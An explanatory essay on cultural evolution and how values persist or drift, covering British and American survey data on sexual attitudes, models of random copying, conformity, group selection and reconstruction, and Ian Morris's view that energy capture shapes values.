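# Cultural drift and the long-run evolution of values under new technology

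## What it means for values to persist, drift or be selected

Cultural evolution is change over time in the beliefs, values, norms and practices that people learn from one another. Anthropologists took up the idea in the nineteenth century, and since the 1970s researchers from several disciplines have built mathematical models of it, partly with tools from population genetics and epidemiology. Their work can help answer whether the things people care about now will still matter to their descendants once new technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), has changed how people live and whom they learn from.

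Attitudes to premarital sex have changed a lot within living memory. Clery (2023), in *A liberalisation in attitudes?*, reports four decades of answers to the British Social Attitudes survey. The share of Britons who thought premarital sex "not wrong at all" rose from 42% in 1983 to 78% in 2022, and approval of same-sex relations rose further, from 17% to 67%. Opinion on affairs by married people hardly changed, with 58% calling them always wrong in 1983 and 57% in 2022. *Changes in American Adults' Sexual Behavior and Attitudes, 1972-2012* (2015) reports that the share of US adults who saw nothing wrong in premarital sex rose from 29% in the early 1970s to 58% by 2010–2012, again without a matching rise in tolerance of affairs.

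Researchers studying a shift like this usually start by finding out who changed. People may change their minds as they age, so each generation shifts at the same stage of life (an age effect). Something may affect the whole society, so all generations shift at the same time (a period effect). Or people may mostly keep the views of their youth, while the average shifts because older generations die and younger ones with different views replace them (cohort replacement).

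Clery found that British attitudes to premarital sex changed mostly through cohort replacement. In 2022, 64% of Britons aged 70 or over saw nothing wrong in it, 62 percentage points more than people of that age in 1983. These were different people, the youngest of whom had been about thirty in 1983. There are also signs of a period effect since 2012, with all but the oldest generation growing more approving. Downey's *Sexual morality* separates the two effects statistically in American data from 1972 to 2024, over which opposition to premarital sex fell from about 47% to about 20%. More than 70% of people born in 1900 objected, compared with close to 10% of those born in the 2000s, while the period effect was only about 8 points and reversed between 1980 and 2000. In both countries, many people of all ages also changed their minds about same-sex relations.

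Cohort replacement does not explain why the young differed from their parents in the first place. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because accidents of who copies whom should largely average out among tens of millions of people, and they would hardly push Britain and the United States in the same direction for forty years. New circumstances are a more likely explanation. Between 1983 and 2022, the share of Britons with no religion rose from 31% to 50%, and 92% of that group now see nothing wrong in premarital sex, compared with 32% to 75% across the religious groups. Far more people also hold degrees, more couples live together unmarried, and the contraceptive pill had arrived two decades before the survey began. The young may also have imitated people they admired, or each other. Some people may have dropped their objection to premarital sex because they looked for harm in it and found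 none.

The survey answers fit several of these explanations. Similarly, Clery offers two possible explanations for the generational pattern in views on marriage and parenthood. Religion may have lost influence, or each generation may form its views in early adulthood from the families it sees around it and then keep them.

### How people acquire values from one another

A value is a lasting judgement, held by a person or group, about what is good or worth pursuing. A norm is a shared rule of conduct that people follow partly because others expect them to and punish breaches. A society can keep fidelity as a value, for example, while dropping the norm that couples must wait until marriage to have sex. Values and norms are both cultural traits, a term for any belief, value, norm or practice that people acquire from one another, including recipes and boat designs.

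Norms can substantially affect how people live and die. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, two founders of the modern study of cultural evolution, begin *Culture Is Essential* with violence in the American South, where the homicide rate between 1865 and 1915 was ten times that of the whole United States when they wrote. They cite the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who trace the difference to a culture of honour that Southerners learned from one another, in which a man who lets an insult pass loses standing.

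Such traits can evolve only if people differ in them (variation), people pass them on (transmission), and some traits are more likely than others to survive and spread (selection). Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015), in *Cultural Evolution*, illustrate this with a young hunter who wants to know how long to make his arrows. He picks out the three hunters who bring home the most game, measures their arrows and makes his own to the average length. His elders have transmitted a length to him, although he copied no single arrow, and he has selected by ignoring the other hunters. Variation persists because hunting luck fluctuates and people copy imperfectly. If everyone learns this way and one length is best, arrows will converge on it over the generations, even if no one understands aerodynamics.

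The results of holding a value are much harder to see than the results of using an arrow. A hunter sees at once that an arrow has missed a deer, but a person cannot try marrying both early and late, and learns how the choice turned out only decades later. Boyd and Richerson, in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, count family organisation among the traits that people can neither easily test nor easily observe in others, and they think this is why people rarely stray far from custom in such matters.

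Cultural traits are passed on in three ways. In vertical transmission children learn from their parents, in oblique transmission they learn from other elders such as teachers and priests, and in horizontal transmission people learn from their peers. Where children learn only from their parents, and copy them without preference, a value can become more common only if its holders raise more children than other people do. When people also learn from teachers and friends, a value can spread quickly among those whose parents never held it, and it can spread even if it reduces the number of children its holders have. The Shakers, a celibate American sect, had no vertical transmission and depended entirely on converts. Boyd and Richerson list them among the sects that failed to recruit.

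Learners are also selective about whom they copy. Conformist bias is a tendency to adopt the majority trait more often than its share alone would predict. Suppose six of a teenager's ten friends see nothing wrong with premarital sex. She would have a 60% chance of adopting that view if she copied a friend at random, and a higher chance if she is a conformist. This bias protects an established norm while most people hold it and hastens its collapse once they don't. How common the bias is remains uncertain. Chudek and colleagues report experiments in which some people learned this way while others ignored how common a behaviour was, and theoretical models differ on how often conformity should be advantageous.

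Prestige bias is a tendency to copy people whom others already pay attention to. It is a shortcut for learners who cannot judge skill for themselves. In one experiment that Chudek and colleagues describe, adults designing a virtual arrowhead copied both the players with the best results and the players whom others had been watching, particularly when their own designs did badly. A learner cannot tell whether a great hunter succeeds because of his spears, the hours he hunts or the gods he worships, so it can make sense to copy all three. Values with no bearing on success can therefore spread along with the habits that produced it.

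### Two meanings of "cultural drift"

The simplest model in the field assumes that learners have no biases about what or whom they copy. Each learner copies a randomly chosen peer or parent, so the chance of acquiring a variant equals its share in the previous generation. Shares still change randomly, because a finite group of learners rarely copies variants in exact proportion to how common they are. In a village of fifty, a custom held by only five people can die out within a few generations because few others happened to copy them. This random change in how common variants are is called neutral drift.

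The economist Robin Hanson uses "cultural drift" differently, to mean the movement of a culture's shared norms away from what lets that culture survive and grow. We call this maladaptive drift. In *i fear maladaptive culture*, he worries that the norms people copy without question now change fast, while the world has few distinct cultures left and little selection among them.

Drift can be both neutral, meaning that its cause is random, and maladaptive, meaning that its outcome is harmful. But neutral drift is often harmless, as when potters in neighbouring valleys slowly come to paint different patterns, and maladaptive drift need not be random. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, Richerson and Boyd warn that prestige bias can set off a runaway process like the one that may have produced the peacock's tail, with each generation admiring and copying a little more of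 the same trait. Such a process has a steady direction, which neutral drift lacks. The shift in British attitudes is too large and too regular to be neutral drift. Whether it is part of a maladaptive drift depends on how the new norms affect a society's capacity to sustain itself, and an attitude survey provides no evidence about that.

### Adaptive for whom, and good for whom

A trait is adaptive if it tends to make its carriers, or the group that holds it, survive and multiply. Being adaptive is separate from being morally good. A norm that sends young men out to seize their neighbours' land is cruel, though it may be highly adaptive for the raiders. A couple who stay childless to nurse the sick leave no descendants, but most people would call what they do good. People who regret that a value is dying out, or are glad that it is spreading, therefore need a reason other than its success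 or failure.

A trait can spread without benefiting its carriers or their group. One example is the ambition to become a successful professional, which often goes with a long education and a late start on a family. Richerson and Boyd argue, in the same passage that Hanson quotes, that beliefs which bring prestige and economic success in modern societies may also lower fertility, but spread anyway because people imitate the prestigious. Collins writes in *Maladaptive ideas* that professionals without children can still succeed culturally if they shape the goals of their students, employees and subordinates. The ambition therefore spreads, while its carriers gain money and standing but do worse biologically because they leave fewer descendants. The effect on the group depends on how groups compete. A society of ambitious professionals may grow rich and attract imitators abroad, which favours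 it for a while, but it may also shrink with every generation unless it recruits from outside.

Collins questions this account of small families, doubting that professional work itself limits reproduction. He notes that economists usually describe fertility as a rational choice between having many children and investing more in each. If they are right, imitation has not misled parents into having small families. The conflict between levels would remain, because a choice that suits the parents can still leave the group smaller.

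Natural selection left people open to traits that reduce their number of descendants. Boyd and Richerson explain this as a drawback of social learning, which lets a population build up knowledge that no individual could work out alone. Their favourite example is the Arctic kayak. A young Aleut cannot tell whether his father's design beats every alternative. He can try a modification or two, but beyond that he has to trust what he sees. The same trust leads people to adopt bad ideas, but people who rejected every doubtful tradition would lose the kayak too. Imitation is therefore beneficial on average, though it fails in particular cases, and the argument does not guarantee that it will stay beneficial when conditions change quickly.

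### What it would mean for human values to persist

People who hope that human values will persist may mean different things. The most literal meaning is that the same norms stay in force. By that standard, the British values of 1983 have only partly persisted, since the norm against adultery remains but the norm against premarital sex has largely gone. Few people would want every norm to persist in this way, if only because every norm of 1883 would then still be in force too.

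A looser hope is that broad concerns such as care for others, fairness, loyalty and keeping promises will last while the rules that express them change. Downey's reading of the American data gives this some support. Opposition to affairs, which break a vow and hurt somebody, has barely changed in fifty years. He suggests that objections based on concrete harm are more stable than those based on social norms, morality or religion. As he says, this is only a conjecture, because multiple-choice answers do not reveal what respondents had in mind. A weakness of the looser standard is that, with enough ingenuity, one can describe almost any change as an old concern in a new form, so anyone who claims that a concern has persisted should be able to say what would count as losing it.

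One can also care less about the content of values than about how people revise them. On this understanding, human values persist if later generations still argue, learn from experience and change their minds by methods that people today would recognise as sound, whatever they conclude. A society could then drop many present norms, and even some present concerns, and its values would still persist. They would not persist if it kept all its norms only because nobody was able to question them any more. It is hard to say which influences belong to the process of revision and which corrupt it. Open debate presumably belongs and brainwashing does not, but much ordinary imitation is somewhere in between.

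Five views of how values change and what may become of them differ on which of these kinds of persistence to expect and which to want. One is that values follow the way people make a living, so a new economy will in time bring new values. Hanson argues that modern culture has lost the selection that once kept it adaptive, and that its norms are moving away from what a society needs to survive. Some writers expect that advanced AI could fix a set of values in place for a very long time, a state they call lock-in. Others fear value erosion, in which competition rewards whoever sacrifices what people care about, until little of it remains. And some philosophers and historians hold that values change at least partly for reasons, so some changes are corrections and preserving present values exactly as they are would be a mistake.

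## How models of cultural change work

The five views disagree partly about which mechanisms drive changes in values. A mathematical model isolates one mechanism and shows where it would lead if nothing else were going on. Jansson (2026) explains in *Modelling cultural evolution* that if a model reproduces an observed pattern, its mechanism is sufficient to produce that pattern, but other mechanisms may be sufficient too. A model that fails to reproduce the pattern is more informative, because it shows that its mechanism cannot be the whole explanation.

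Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman set out much of the mathematics in *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), and Boyd and Richerson built on it in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). In the formulas below, p is the share of people who hold a value and p′ is the share after one more round of copying. A round lasts about a generation if children learn the value from their elders, and perhaps a year or less if people pick it up from their friends.

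### Copying at random

In the neutral model, each of N people copies one randomly chosen member of the previous round. Let H be the chance that two randomly chosen people hold different variants. Two learners copy the same person with probability 1/N, in which case they agree. Otherwise they copy two different people, who disagree with probability H. Each round therefore multiplies H by 1 − 1/N, and after t rounds

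H(t) = H(0)(1 − 1/N)^t

A population of 100 loses half its variety in 69 rounds, while a population of 1,000 takes 693. After 100 rounds, the smaller population has kept 37% of its variety and the larger one 90%. A country of 50 million people would take about 35 million rounds to lose half its variety.

The rate of drift depends on the effective population size, N_e, which is rarely the number of people in the country. In *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022) define N_e as the size of an idealised population that would drift at the same rate as the real one. For a constant population of N people, N_e = (N − 1)/σ², where σ² measures how unequally people influence learners. If everyone in each round copies one of ten randomly chosen role models, N_e is about ten however many people are learning, and half the variety disappears in about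 seven rounds. N_e also depends on past population sizes. Deffner and colleagues calculate that a population of 1,000 that had shrunk to ten people ten generations earlier has an effective size of about 92.

People also invent new variants, so variety need not fall to zero. If each learner in a population of N people invents one with a small probability μ, losses and inventions eventually balance, and two randomly chosen people then hold the same variant with probability 1/(1 + 2Nμ). With μ = 0.005, this probability is 1/2 for a population of 100 and 1/11 for a population of 1,000.

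### What baby names can and cannot show

Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004), in *Random drift and culture change*, tested the neutral model on first names, prehistoric pottery and patent citations. Their simulations of random copying produced a few very common variants and many rare ones, in proportions close to a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes of a graph are logarithmic. First names in the 1990 US census followed the same pattern. The line was steeper for girls' names than for boys'. Bentley and colleagues used the greater number of girls' names to predict a gap of 0.13 between the two slopes, and found a gap of 0.14 in decade-by-decade records. Hahn and Bentley, in *Drift as a mechanism for cultural change*, had already found a power law for US baby names in every decade of the twentieth century.

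Bentley and colleagues concluded that cultural and economic choices are often "value-neutral". They acknowledged that population geneticists have long struggled to tell neutral models from models with selection. They also acknowledged that neutrality among the baby names in use does not mean parents would accept any name.

Later studies found selection in the same kind of data. O'Dwyer and Kandler (2017), in *Inferring processes of cultural transmission*, analysed a complete list of Australian baby names. The popular names looked neutral, but the rare ones did not, and a bias against new names could reproduce the whole distribution. Researchers with only a list of popular names would have missed the evidence of this bias. Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012), in *You Name It*, found that names rise and fall almost deterministically, rather like infections, even though the overall distribution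 resembles what pure drift would produce.

A distribution of this kind does not show the order in which names rose and fell. *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture* (Newberry and Plotkin, 2021) used that order, following the names of 245 million Americans from 1935 onwards. Names given to about one baby in 10,000 grew by 1.4% a year on average, while names given to more than one in 100 declined by 1.6%. The data decisively ruled out random copying, which would produce neither trend. The same pattern appeared in France, Norway and the Netherlands. It need not contradict the Australian bias against new names, because rare names are not necessarily new. A name given to one American baby in 10,000 already has a few hundred new bearers a year, so it has survived the stage at which most invented names disappear.

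Later research has also challenged other early examples of drift. *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds* (2004) attributed most changes in the popularity of breeds in America to chance, but Newberry and Plotkin found that rare breeds consistently gained popularity faster than common ones, probably because owners like novelty. Kandler and Shennan (2013) found that neutral copying could not adequately explain changes in early Neolithic pottery decoration. Crema, Kandler and Shennan warn in *Revealing patterns of cultural transmission from frequency data* (2016) that researchers can also go wrong by assuming that a cultural system had reached equilibrium.

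A good fit to a power law shows that random copying could have produced a distribution of cultural traits, but it is weak evidence that random copying did. Names are among the most arbitrary cultural traits, and even they are under selection. Values, which people argue about and teach deliberately, are unlikely to be closer to neutral. Chance is most likely to matter for values in small communities, or where a few people influence everyone else.

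### Preferring one value to another

Now suppose that learners are slightly more willing to copy people who hold one particular value. They give each holder a weight of 1 + s and everyone else a weight of 1, so that

p′ = p(1 + s)/(1 + sp)

Each round multiplies the odds, the number of holders for each non-holder, by 1 + s. If s is 0.1 and 1% of people hold the value at first, about 9% hold it after 24 rounds, half after 48 and 99% after 96. The share of holders follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, rising slowly at first, steeply in the middle and slowly again near the top. A small advantage can therefore spread a value through most of a society if it lasts, although few people would notice the change during the first quarter of the process.

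The model assumes that enough people already hold a value that it is unlikely to disappear by chance. If only one person in a large population holds it, it will die out more than four times in five, even with a 10% advantage.

Newberry and Plotkin measured such an advantage for biblical names, which grew faster than other names at every level of popularity. Biblical names made up nearly 40% of the most common names but only 2% of the rarest.

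The British survey answers can be put into the same form. The odds of seeing nothing wrong in premarital sex rose from 0.72 in 1983 to 3.5 in 2022, equivalent to growth of about 4% a year. For same-sex relations, the equivalent rate was about 6%. These figures describe the pace of change but not its cause, because the formula would be the same whether people adopted the new view because celebrities held it or because they had found good reasons for it.

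The shape of the curve also doesn't establish which process caused a change. According to Jansson, American acceptance of gay marriage has risen in a straight line over fifty years, while opinion on abortion rights has changed little. A straight rise could be the middle of an S-curve, but many other processes could also produce it. In *Words as alleles*, Reali and Griffiths (2010) even obtained S-curves of language change from a neutral model, in which no variant had any advantage.

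### Following the majority

Conformists respond to how common a value is, whatever its content. Boyd and Richerson's formula, as *Conformity in mate choice* gives it, is

p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

D measures the strength of the conformist bias, from 0 to 1. Boyd and Richerson assumed that each learner observes three people. If D is 1, the learner always joins the majority among the three, and if D is 0, she copies one of them at random. The last bracket is positive if more than half the population holds the value and negative if less than half does, so the majority grows.

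If D = 0.5 and 60% of people in a society think that couples should marry before having sex, the share rises to 62.4% after one round and 97% after ten. If the share starts at 40%, it falls to 37.6% after one round and 3% after ten. The two societies end up with opposite norms, although their members learn in the same way and neither norm has any advantage.

Chance can easily create that initial difference. If 25 settlers leave a population evenly divided over the norm, there is about a one in five chance that ten or fewer of them favour it. Another group may start with fifteen. Conformity then preserves a chance difference that would otherwise have faded. So a historian who finds opposite norms in two neighbouring societies need not assume that their conditions ever differed.

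Jansson illustrates this with people choosing among five restaurants. If each new guest picks a restaurant roughly in proportion to the number of people already there, the most popular one changes over the evening. If guests favour crowded restaurants more than proportionally, one of the five comes to dominate. Even a quite weak bias can have this effect. In *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, learners raise each trait's share to a power, and with a power of 1.1 the initially more common trait displaces its rival. *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* extends the result to many variants. If each learner observes three people, the variant that was most common at the start replaces all the others.

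Conformity can also stop a preferred value from spreading. Suppose that a new value has the 10% advantage of the previous model but that learners also conform with D = 0.5. When the two effects are combined, the new value spreads only if more than about 40% of the population holds it at the start, and otherwise it dies out. An old norm can therefore survive after most of the reasons for it have gone, then collapse quickly once enough people have abandoned it. The real collapse may be faster than the formula implies. *Conformity in mate choice* points out that learners who see only three people cannot easily tell which side has a narrow majority, while experiments show that people can be surprisingly good at it.

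Baby names show the opposite pattern, since parents tend to avoid the most common ones. People presumably want names to be distinctive but want their own conduct to fit in, so we can infer little about norms from measurements of names.

### Selection between groups

Some norms cost the people who follow them but help their group. A norm of volunteering for a dangerous common defence is one example. Whether it spreads depends on how much it loses inside each group and how much it gains because groups that follow it do better. The geneticist George Price found an equation that separates the two:

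change in p̄ = Cov(w, p)/w̄ + E(wΔp)/w̄

Here p is the share of people in a group who hold the norm, and p̄ is the share across all groups. A group's success, w, is the number of people who carry its culture afterwards, whether they were born into it or joined, divided by the number who carried it before. The first term is the between-group part, which is positive if the norm is more common in more successful groups. The second is the within-group part, which is the average change in p inside groups, weighted towards more successful ones.

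Suppose two groups have 100 people each. In the first, 80% hold the norm, and in the second 20% do, so the overall share is 50%. Within each group the norm loses five percentage points because volunteers die or young people admire those who stayed at home. But the first group grows to 120 people while the second shrinks to 80. The first now has 90 holders and the second has 12, for a total of 102 out of 200, or 51%. The between-group part added six percentage points to the overall share, and the within-group part subtracted five.

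If people then marry and move between the groups until the shares are 60% and 40%, the overall share is still 50%, but the difference between the groups is a third of what it was. If success depends on the share of volunteers as before, the gap in growth is also a third as large. The between-group part therefore falls to a ninth of its earlier size, about 0.7 points, while the norm still loses five points inside each group. The norm now declines overall, although volunteering is as useful to a group as before.

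If people in struggling groups copy the norms of successful ones, imitation spreads the successful groups' culture. But it also makes the groups more alike, which leaves fewer differences for later selection to act on. If people copy other groups' habits regardless of whether those habits contribute to success, the groups still become more alike, but the useful norms don't spread.

Conformity can counteract mixing, because newcomers who adopt the local majority's norms leave the difference between groups intact. Boyd and Richerson therefore treat conformist transmission and cultural group selection in the same chapter. A norm is hardest to sustain when it disadvantages the people who follow it and societies are few, similar and in constant contact. The Price equation is only a way of accounting for change and holds whatever the causes, so it does not predict that such a norm will vanish.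 It does show that the norm would need some other support, such as punishment of people who break it, to keep from becoming less common within each society.

### Chasing a moving target

So far the conditions that make a norm useful have stayed the same. Suppose instead that there is a best level of some trait for a society's survival, such as how much people save for hard times, and that this target moves by a fixed amount each generation. Selection pulls the average towards the target. The pull is stronger if the gap is wide, if people differ a lot (so that there are better alternatives to select) and if being off target matters more for what spreads. The average eventually follows at the same speed as the target but remains behind it by

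lag = speed of the target / (variety × strength of selection)

Variety here is the statistical variance of the trait. With a speed of 0.01, a variety of 1 and a selection strength of 0.1, the lag is 0.1, a tenth of the typical difference between people. With a speed of 0.05, a variety of 0.25 and a selection strength of 0.02, the lag is 10. The lag is a hundred times greater even though no input changed by more than a factor of five, because the changes multiply.

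A lag of that size builds up slowly. A culture that started on target would be only about 0.5 behind after ten generations and would take about 140 generations to reach half the final lag, so it could seem well adapted for centuries after it began to fall behind. Hanson's worry about modern culture follows the same logic, since he thinks all three inputs have worsened.

Selection in this model does not require societies to collapse. People may copy whoever copes best with the new conditions, or work out for themselves what has gone wrong, and either would add to the pull. However, in the models that Chudek and colleagues review, social learning is worthwhile when the environment changes a lot, but not when each generation's challenges are so different that its parents' practices are no longer worth copying.

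### Do people copy values or reconstruct them?

All five models treat values as something people adopt from one another. But a child who sees her sister give away half her sweets has to infer why. She might conclude that people should share equally, that older children should give to younger ones, or that her sister shared because their mother was watching.

*On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (Henrich and Boyd, 2002) summarises an objection from the anthropologists Dan Sperber and Scott Atran. They argue that ideas are not discrete units like genes, so models of replicating units are inappropriate for culture. They also argue that people pass ideas on too inaccurately and incompletely for selective copying to have the effects these models attribute to it. Sperber holds that ideas remain recognisable because human minds tend to reconstruct them in similar ways. He calls the forms that people's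 inferences tend towards "attractors".

Modellers can accept much of this. As the earlier example showed, arrow lengths can evolve without exact copying. Chudek and colleagues note that about half of the 38 models in Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book use continuous traits and let the accuracy of transmission vary. Shared attractors can also make discrete models more appropriate. If everyone who hears a muddled rule for dividing food remembers it as either "equal shares" or "shares according to need", the population contains two variants, and modellers can count them and study how they spread.

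It is also possible to put reconstruction into the formula. Suppose that 10% of people who learn from an equal-shares family nevertheless come to favour need, while 30% of those who learn from a need-based family come to favour equal shares. Then

p′ = 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p)

and the share who favour equality settles at 75%, wherever it starts. If it begins at 10%, it is already about 70% after five rounds. This is the reverse of the conformist model, in which a small initial difference decided the outcome for good. If human psychology contains strong attractors towards fairness or care for children, these concerns could survive centuries of bad copying. Attractors might also depend on circumstances, so that people who grow up in a new economy draw different conclusions from the same lessons.

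*Cultural selection and biased transformation* (Mesoudi 2020) treats selective copying and systematic reconstruction as two dynamics of cultural evolution. The two can be hard to tell apart mathematically. Reali and Griffiths modelled learners who infer a language from what they hear instead of copying it, and found that a chain of such learners is equivalent to the standard model of genetic drift. In *Hanging On To The Edges* (2017), Nettle sees a deeper problem for any unified theory, which is that cultural cases differ greatly and resemble genetic inheritance to different degrees. That seems right for values. A dietary taboo that children recite word for word is much closer to a copied unit than a general sense of fairness, so a model that works for the taboo may fail for fairness.

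### What researchers have measured for values

Surveys have measured what share of people hold each of many values, in some countries for half a century. Researchers can use these surveys to calculate how fast the odds of holding a value are changing, as in the British examples, but cannot determine from them alone how much of the change comes from a preference for the new value.

Opinion surveys do not record whom people learned their values from, so the effective population size is unknown. Deffner and colleagues stress that estimating it requires detailed knowledge of how a trait passes between people, and that each trait in a population may have its own effective size. An estimate for names therefore could not be applied to views on marriage.

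Existing experiments on conformity don't provide a value of D for a sexual or religious norm, and researchers can't infer one just from how people respond to majorities. Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, simulated populations and found that the S-shaped response usually taken as a sign of conformity can appear without any conformist bias. *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution* addresses the wider problem that different ways of learning can produce similar patterns in a population. To distinguish these ways of learning, researchers would need to follow individuals and the people they learn from over many years.

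Researchers studying selection between groups can use surveys to measure how much societies differ in a value, and censuses to measure how fast their populations grow. It is harder to count the people who adopt another society's value without moving or converting, and to show that the value itself made that society successful.

The moving-target model has the least evidence for its inputs. Surveys measure how much people's values vary, using their own scales, such as five grades of agreement. But nobody knows which point on such a scale is best for a society's survival, how fast that point moves, or how strongly selection pulls people towards it. The lags of 0.1 and 10 are therefore illustrations, and no one can yet calculate the lag for a real society.

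## The view that values follow the way people make a living

The historian Ian Morris thinks energy moves the target in the moving-target model. He argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that people have found three main ways to get energy, that each way lets only certain kinds of society succeed, and that people come to hold the values that suit their kind of society.

Morris opens with an example from a Greek farming village where he joined an excavation in 1982. An old man rode past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him, bent under a heavy sack. When a student asked why she wasn't riding, the man answered that she didn't have a donkey. Back in Birmingham, Morris would have thought such a husband selfish, but the man saw nothing odd in it. Morris explains the difference by saying that the man held the values of a farming society and he himself held those of a society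 that burns fossil fuels.

### Energy and values in three stages

People need about 2,000 kilocalories of food a day. Foragers, who live off wild plants and animals, use about 5,000, including the energy for cooking. The table gives rough energy figures for each stage and the attitudes Morris considers typical of it, mostly taken from the LessWrong essay *Review: Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*.

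| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilocalories per person per day | about 5,000 | from 5,000 up to about 36,000 | about 120,000 in rich countries, give or take a factor of two |
| Political hierarchy | wrong | right | wrong |
| Inequality of wealth | wrong | right | tolerable |
| Male dominance | tolerable | right | wrong |
| Violence | often tolerable | less tolerable | rarely tolerable |
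| Deaths by violence | about 10% | about 5% | 0.7% today |

The evidence behind some of these entries is thin. Ancient foragers left only bones and tools, and modern ones live on land that farmers didn't want. Few peasants could write, so what we know of their values comes largely from archaeology and twentieth-century fieldwork. The energy figures are estimates too. Morris (2022) recalls in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run* that the geoscientist Earl Cook published a long-run series in 1971 without giving sources. When Morris gathered his own data to improve on it, he got similar numbers.

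Foragers move around, so they can't accumulate much, and they can get away from a bully by camping elsewhere. They also tend to gang up on anyone who tries to become chief. Farmers have to stay with their fields. Farming societies also had to organise irrigation, roads and armies, and the ones that won out did so from the top down. Once a farming society captured about 10,000 kilocalories per person per day, its towns grew past 10,000 people and a small group began to govern the rest.

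Morris attributes forced labour to a shortage of people willing to work for wages. Families with enough land preferred to work it, and employers could rarely pay enough to hire them, so employers who needed many workers used violence. He attributes male dominance partly to the upper-body strength that ploughing and irrigation required, partly to higher birth rates, and partly to men's concern that their land should go to their own children. In his view both institutions were "functionally necessary" to farming societies above the 10,000-kilocalorie level.

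Fossil fuels changed these calculations. Factories paid enough to attract free workers, who could buy factory goods that serfs and slaves rarely could. Machines replaced muscle, families had fewer children, and a society that kept women or the poor out of skilled work wasted talent that its rivals used. Large differences in wealth remained more acceptable than they were among foragers, presumably because such differences reward enterprise. In *Each age gets the inequality it needs*, Morris (2016) writes that Louis XIV living among foragers would be "a bad combination", and that the same is true of !Kung San foragers living as serfs.

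### Why people would come to hold useful values

In Wiblin and Harris's interview *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us* (2022), Morris says that energy flows determine the good and bad consequences of whatever people decide. He doesn't claim that energy changes anyone's character. People choose without knowing which choice will turn out well, and those who choose badly suffer for it. Nineteenth-century Britons noticed that their country was doing well, and some credited its parliament and proposed giving more people a say. By the end of the century, anyone who defended slavery was beginning to look like a crackpot.

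Societies also compete. A farming society that kept the foragers' dislike of chiefs might lose a war to a neighbouring kingdom, or its members might copy that kingdom. Pitetti (2017), reviewing the book, summarises the result as an overwhelming likelihood that all farming societies will eventually adopt the same value system. Morris writes that "each age gets the thought it needs". In the Price equation, this means the between-group term outweighs the within-group term. Children who grow up under a king can revere him sincerely, so the process doesn't require people to be cynical.

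The best evidence for this account is that people in several parts of the world took up farming independently and most of their societies became steeply hierarchical. Mesopotamia and Mesoamerica, for example, both developed kingship without influencing each other. The evidence for the third stage is weaker, because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. Countries that industrialised later were also trading with, imitating or resisting the West, so it's harder to tell whether fossil fuels or Western influence changed their values.

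### Growing up secure

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel argue that the economy shapes values through existential security in childhood, meaning how far people can take survival for granted as they grow up. Where food is desperately scarce, it is realistic to fear outsiders and stick to one's group. People who grow up expecting to survive can care more about free expression, the environment and equality between the sexes, and they are more tolerant of people unlike themselves. Inglehart proposed in the 1970s that the security of the post-war decades was producing a generation with these values. If people keep the outlook of their youth, prosperity changes a society's values decades later, mainly as younger generations replace older ones.

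The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) places societies on two axes that Inglehart and Welzel devised. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values. According to sample items listed on the blog Vivid Maps, people at the traditional end want more respect for authority, feel strong national pride and think obedience and faith are more important for a child to learn than independence. The second axis runs from survival to self-expression values. People at the survival end put economic and physical security first, distrust others and think homosexuality is never justifiable. Inglehart and Welzel associate movement along the first axis mainly with industrialisation, and movement along the second with the later shift to services and knowledge work.

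Countries that score high on self-expression values are much more likely to pass laws favourable to gay people, though this is partly to be expected because the scale includes attitudes to homosexuality. These countries also tend to have more women in high political, economic and academic positions, which is a more independent check.

This theory doesn't depend on some societies outcompeting others. It also implies that values could move back if a generation grew up insecure, even in a country with plenty of energy. Robin Hanson's related explanation in *Staying Like Foragers* treats modern values as mainly a return to forager ways by rich people who feel free to live that way.

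### How a device can leave a norm without a point

Morris, Inglehart and Welzel describe whole economies, while philosophers who study "techno-moral change", such as Tsjalling Swierstra, look at how particular technologies alter particular norms. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, sort the effects into three domains: how people make moral decisions, relate to one another and perceive situations. Their mechanisms include adding options, changing the burdens of a decision and enabling new relationships.

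One example is the contraceptive pill and the norm against premarital sex. Without reliable contraception, an unmarried woman who had sex risked having a child with no father bound to support it. Her parents might have to support the child, so they had reason to enforce the norm, and she had reason to obey it.

The pill let a woman have sex with little risk of pregnancy and without relying on her partner to prevent it. This made breaking the norm against sex before marriage less risky, while following it still meant waiting or marrying early. New kinds of relationship then became practical, such as living together for years before deciding whether to marry. Parents who saw such couples come to no harm had less reason to object. As fewer people punished breaches, the expectations that had sustained the norm disappeared, and the wish to conform could now lead people to break it.

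This explanation fits the British figures on adultery well. The pill did not make adultery less of a broken promise, and opinion on it hardly changed. But the explanation doesn't directly account for why approval of same-sex relations rose even faster than approval of premarital sex, so something else, perhaps growing security, must have contributed. Economists have tried to measure the separate effects of contraception, the plough and television, and without evidence of that kind this explanation is only plausible.

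People also need concepts before they can see what a device has changed. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to Danaher and Sætra, gives "reproductive autonomy" and "brain death" as examples. A ventilator can keep a patient's heart beating after the brain has permanently stopped working. Whether removing the heart for transplant then kills the patient depends on what counts as death. People have to decide that through argument, so even here technology doesn't determine the new norm by itself. In *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, Hopster, Steinert and colleagues examine four historical episodes of radical moral change and likewise find several mechanisms at work.

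### The Neolithic, which nobody chose

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, applies the same thinking to the Neolithic, when people took up farming. In his view, changes in values largely followed changes in technology and the economy, and nobody chose the outcome. The first farmers were trying to feed themselves and could not have known that their descendants would live under kings.

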